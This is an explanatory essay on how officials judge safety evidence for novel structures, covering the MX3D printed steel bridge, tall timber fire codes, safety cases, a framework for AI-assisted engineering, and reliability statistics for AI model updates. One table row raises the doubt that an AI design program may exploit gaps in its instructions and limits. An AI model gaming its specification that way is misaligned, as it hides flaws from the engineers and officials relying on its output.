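MX3D, a company that grew out of the Amsterdam design studio Joris Laarman Lab, built the footbridge. Its robots print steel by melting welding wire and laying it down in layers. Ingenia's *3D printing a bridge with a twin* reports that nobody had printed large steel objects when the studio took up the idea around 2014. The city rejected the first bridge design, a skeletal frame, because heavy boats could have hit its lower limbs. On the advice of the engineering firm Arup, the team started again with a simple U-shaped beam, which Laarman thickened or thinned using images of the calculated stresses. Four robots printed the 6-tonne bridge in six months.

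No bridge code covered the material or the design, so universities including Imperial College London tested both, starting with small samples. *Testing the world's first 3D-printed metal bridge* (Heston, 2023) describes how researchers pulled on strips cut from printed sheet along, across and diagonally to the weld lines. The diagonal strips were stiffer because the steel's crystals line up with the flow of heat during printing. Strips with the wavy surface that the robots leave performed about 20% worse than strips machined smooth. The researchers then compressed printed tubes, which buckled where laser scans had shown the worst surface flaws. This helps with approval because engineers can use scans to see where to expect problems.

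Tests of the whole bridge came last, and each one allowed wider use. *Testing and initial verification of the world's first metal 3D printed bridge* (Gardner, Kyvelou and colleagues, 2020) reports that the bridge first carried the full load expected in normal service. The team then let the public walk on it, with controlled access, at a design fair in October 2018. The following year, at the University of Twente, it carried 20 tonnes, about the weight of 270 adults, and moved much as the computer model had predicted.

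Amsterdam then granted a permit for two years. A city inspector delayed the installation to have the canal wall checked for defects. Queen Máxima opened the bridge in July 2021. More than 100 sensors measured strain, movement, vibration and the weather. The readings went to the Alan Turing Institute in London for use in a digital twin, a computer model that engineers update with measurements from the real structure.

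Within weeks, NL Times (2021) reported that access was difficult and dangerous for older and disabled people, a complaint the sensors did not help with. The city had planned a ramp, but it was late, so officials put up a sign and marked the hazard with yellow paint.

In the main published result of the monitoring, *Operational data collection and analysis for a smart 3D-printed footbridge* (2025) reports that engineers could separate the effects of temperature from those of pedestrians in the data, and tell walking from running. Separating out temperature matters because a 12-metre stainless steel bridge lengthens by nearly 6 mm when it warms by 30°C, which could easily hide a small change caused by damage.

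Workers removed the bridge in October 2023, after its permit had ended, according to Fabbaloo's *MX3D bridge removed after two year permit expires* (2023). Two years at a busy crossing showed that the bridge could carry ordinary crowds, but revealed little about how printed steel ages. The time limit still protected the public, because a flaw that took twenty years to become dangerous would not have had time to do so. Other officials can learn from the trial only if they can see the results. *Data Archive from the MX3D Bridge in Amsterdam*, by Glashier, Kromanis and colleagues, describes sensor records up to 6 July 2023, but an administrative block has delayed the public release of the data.

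### How American codes reached 18 storeys of timber

In early 2016, the International Code Council appointed a committee on tall wood buildings, made up of code officials, fire officials and other interested parties. STRUCTURE magazine's *Groundbreaking* names its leader as Stephen DiGiovanni, a fire protection engineer for Clark County, Nevada. The committee wanted evidence that these buildings could match the fire protection the code already required, which led to five large-scale fire tests.

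A federal laboratory in Maryland ran the tests in two one-bedroom apartments on two levels, each with a corridor leading to a stairway. The tests also covered the performance of connections and the conditions firefighters would meet, according to the American Wood Council's *Understanding the Tall Mass Timber Code Changes* (2022). Thick timber chars on the outside, and the char insulates the wood beneath it, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *How Tall Mass Timber Touches the Sky*. An engineer can therefore estimate how much sound wood will remain after a fire of a given length.

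The Council approved all 14 of the committee's proposals for the 2021 International Building Code. They created three types of timber building, which Building Design + Construction's *Tall mass timber code changes receive final approval* lists:

| Type | Maximum height | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| IV-A | 18 storeys | Gypsum board over all the timber |
| IV-B | 12 storeys | Limited areas of wall and ceiling may stay bare |
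| IV-C | 9 storeys | Timber may stay bare but must resist fire for two hours |

The stages here are building heights instead of periods of time, and taller buildings need more protection. The Council also added requirements for special inspection and for safety during construction, because timber is most exposed before workers cover it.

Opponents said at International Code Council hearings that the proposed code changes for tall wood buildings overreached and lacked technical support. The committee replied in *TWB Response to Concerns Raised at Hearings* (International Code Council, 2018) that it had relied on fire tests and comparisons with buildings the code already allowed. The American Wood Council, whose industry gains from the changes, calls the proposals conservative.

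The five fire tests are stronger evidence than their number suggests because they measured how thick timber burns, which is much the same from one building to the next. The Amsterdam trial, by contrast, mostly gave evidence about one bridge. By the formula for tests without a failure, five passes alone show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of such fires would end badly. The fire tests also could not show how decades of damp would affect a timber tower.

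### What a safety case contains

Both kinds of evidence can go into a safety case, a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that a footbridge can safely carry pedestrians for two years. The argument splits this into smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as a calculation or a load test, and explains why they are enough together. A good safety case also lists its defeaters, the doubts that would invalidate the argument if true. One might be that the tested strips came from flat sheet while the bridge is curved. The applicant has to answer each doubt or admit it as a remaining risk.

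Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, offers a way to organise the evidence when AI does some of the work. Tan's framework, published in October 2026, splits a project into small units and keeps a record for each. The record states the requirement, how anyone will check it, what happens if the check fails, and whether the supporting evidence is complete. It also assigns the unit to one of five arrangements:

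- AI produces the work, and a fixed program checks it against written rules.
- AI produces the work, and a statistical test tuned on many similar cases decides whether to accept it.
- A named person decides, with AI supplying a draft or advice.
- Established software does the work without AI.
- People do the work without AI.

The statistical arrangement suits repeated tasks but not one-off structures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted results are wrong, an engineer needs 299 accepted results without an error, all from one fixed version of the AI.

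Tan tried the framework on a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. In only one of the 17 units was AI allowed to produce work that a program alone could accept. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote code that generated the spar's shape, which passed all 23 geometric checks on the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. The highest stress that counted towards the pass mark was 246.5 newtons per square millimetre, against an allowable 469, which looks like a comfortable margin.

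Tan refused to record a pass. The calculated stress should settle as engineers divide a model into smaller pieces, but here it had risen from 182.6 with larger pieces, by more than the 5% limit Tan had set before the analysis. The rule allowed for a misleading peak where the spar was clamped, but not at the other end, where the load entered. Tan recorded this gap in the rule and referred the question to engineering judgement without changing the rule, whereas an applicant who could rewrite it after seeing the result would have had a pass.

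The trial is limited because Tan designed it and made all the human judgements. Completed records also do not guarantee that a structure is safe, because nobody checks a requirement that falls between two units.

### An application for a printed footbridge

Suppose a company applies to build a footbridge 12 metres long and 2 metres wide over a stream in a city park. An AI system has designed its branching shape, and a robot will print it in stainless steel. At a crowd load of 5 kN per square metre, the bridge must carry 120 kN, or about 160 adults. The company claims that it is safe for pedestrians for two years. Its file could look like this:

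| What the file contains | What it supports | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions, limits, model version and rejected designs | The responsible engineer chose the loads and limits | The program may have exploited a gap in them |
| A recalculation by an independent firm, including the loss of any one branch | The bridge is strong and robust enough | Both firms may have the same loads wrong |
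| An analysis the program never saw, with small flaws in the shape | It will not buckle suddenly | The worst flaw may be one nobody tried |
| Strips cut from test prints in several directions | The printed steel is strong enough | The printer may work differently on curves |
| Printing logs and a scan of the finished surface | The bridge matches the drawings | A faulty sensor produces a faulty log |
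| A load test of the finished bridge | It can carry the full crowd | The test covers one day and one arrangement of load |

The permit file should also name who will read the sensors and show that money is set aside to remove the bridge, since a temporary permit has little effect if nobody can pay for the removal.

The official could open the bridge in stages. For the first three months, an attendant would admit at most 40 people at a time, a quarter of the crowd it was designed for, while engineers compared the bridge's vibration with their predictions. The public could then use it without this limit until the two years ended, with an inspection of the joints every month. If all went well, the city could approve the bridge for ten years with yearly inspections.

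Tan discusses an idea from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety assurance, that may be more useful than any sensor. If engineers can't be very sure of one part, they can add a simpler part that they are sure of. The city could require two ordinary steel beams just below the printed deck for the first two years. The beams would catch the deck if it cracked, though they would spoil the look and add cost.

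The permit should state in advance what closes the bridge:

- It sags 10% more under a standard weight than it did on opening day, after a correction for temperature.
- An inspector finds a crack.
- The sensors that the safety case relies on stop working for more than a week.
- Another bridge from the same program or printer develops a serious fault.
- The owner changes the bridge or lets vehicles onto it.

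The bridge would stay closed until the responsible engineer explained the problem and the official accepted the explanation. If the permit expired before the company supplied new evidence, the company would have to remove the bridge. The readings should go directly to the official, because the owner loses money whenever the bridge closes.

### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose the bridge stands for ten years without trouble. A Bayesian calculation starts with a belief about how likely a flaw is and adjusts it according to how well each possibility fits what happened. If officials start with a 10% chance of a particular hidden flaw, and s is the chance that a flawed bridge would survive the ten years, then:

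chance of a flaw after ten years = 0.1 × s / (0.1 × s + 0.9)

| Type of flaw | Chance that a flawed bridge survives ten years (s) | Chance that the flaw is there after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| A joint with a 20% chance of failing each year in ordinary use | 11% | 1.2% |
| A weakness that only a once-in-50-years load exposes | 82% | 8.3% |
| A crack that needs 40 years to grow | 100% | 10% |

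Ten years without failure almost rule out the first flaw but leave the others nearly as likely as before. Ten bridges that would all share any flaw would provide more evidence. If they all survived ten years and stood far enough apart not to be hit by the same storms, the chance of the second flaw would fall to about 1.5%. The chance of the slow crack would still be 10%.

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no prior belief about a system's reliability. After a trouble-free period t₀, the chance of a further trouble-free period t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). Ten good years therefore give a one-in-two chance of ten more and a one-in-six chance of another fifty. To show from service alone that it met the Eurocode target of one failure in 14,000 over fifty years, the bridge would need about 700,000 years without trouble. The formula's starting assumption doesn't hold for a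 steel footbridge, because calculation and testing have already supplied most of the confidence, to which service adds a little.

### The tenth bridge and the next version

By the tenth bridge, the official could reasonably ask for less evidence. If the model version, printer, wire and joint types had stayed the same, the earlier material tests would still apply, and reviewers could concentrate on how the new design differed. The tenth bridge would still need its own load test, which is cheap and can expose a bad print.

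Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for trust in a design method. After n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For nine sound bridges, that is 10/11, or about 91%. This estimate is generous, because officials know only that the nine bridges have not failed yet.

The answer changes if the company replaces the AI model. Suppose the weakness that had an 8.3% chance of remaining after ten quiet years came from the program, so the next bridge would have it too. Suppose also that the update fixes nothing and has a 5% chance of introducing a new flaw. The chance that the next bridge has at least one of them is 1 − 0.917 × 0.95, or about 13%. That is higher than the 10% the officials began with, so the risk added by the update more than offsets the reduction from ten years of monitoring.

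The company will say the new version is better. Regulators in other fields accept arguments of this kind. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe as the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates what failure rate an assessor should expect from new software, given such a belief. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old software fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new software is no worse. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs, the expected failure rate of the new software is 11%. Ten tests without a failure cut it to 0.5% and 1,000 tests to about 0.1%, but no amount of further testing brings it lower.

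Even an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one should not credit it with the old version's record. The update may have turned a bad fault, which tests would soon reveal, into a milder one that tests usually miss. A program that designs bridges will not get 1,000 tests on real structures. Instead, as with an update to a concrete printer, the official can ask the company to run the new version on the nine old projects and have independent engineers examine every difference in the results. If the company won't pay for that, it can keep using the old version, as long as that version has no known fault.

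### What monitoring cannot do

Sensors are good at detecting slow change. Ingenia describes a Victorian railway viaduct in Leeds that its owner planned to replace because of alarming cracks. Strain gauges costing £30,000 showed that it still performed well under fast trains. This finding saved tens of millions of pounds.

Some failures give too little warning for monitoring to help. A slender branch can buckle, and a brittle weld can snap within a second. The RAAC planks in British schools could also fall without sagging first. Sensors measure only the spots where they sit, so a crack can start undetected between them. Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. In Florida, the footbridge fell after the team had watched its cracks grow.

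Monitoring also can't show how a structure responds to a rare load that doesn't occur during the trial. A load that occurs once in 50 years on average has a 4% chance of occurring during a two-year permit and an 18% chance within ten years. A bridge can therefore match its digital twin every day of the trial without being tested by the most critical storm.

Engineers can use sensor data to save material. Gauges on two new railway bridges in Staffordshire showed that the bridges were much stronger than their loads required. Robert Mair, a British engineer who has long promoted such measurements, thinks better data could make some retaining walls up to 20% thinner. But these savings call for care, because gauges record only the loads a structure has carried so far, and part of its safety margin is there for loads it hasn't yet carried.

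### Reports of near misses

Engineers who find a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt may be reluctant to report it. CROSS, a British scheme that two engineering institutions set up in 2005, lets them do so in confidence. The Institution of Structural Engineers traces the method to NASA, which developed it for American aviation. Staff remove everything that could identify the people or project, a panel of experts comments, and CROSS publishes the result so that others can learn from it. It has received more than 1,000 reports and alerts, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal. The British government has made it the official voluntary reporting system for building safety until 2028.

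Because CROSS is confidential, it receives reports that a regulator might never see, but it also keeps product names secret. If three engineers each reported a weak joint from the same design program, the joints would appear unrelated to readers. Only the scheme's staff could connect them, and only if the engineers had mentioned the program.

Officials could fill this gap by making the permit require the footbridge company to report every serious fault to the regulator, including those it caught before printing. Each report would give the name and version of the program, so the regulator could warn the owners of every bridge made with that version. A company might look less hard for faults if it had to report them, so the regulator should treat reports as routine and penalize only faults that the company hid. Engineers who feared for their jobs could still report faults to CROSS.
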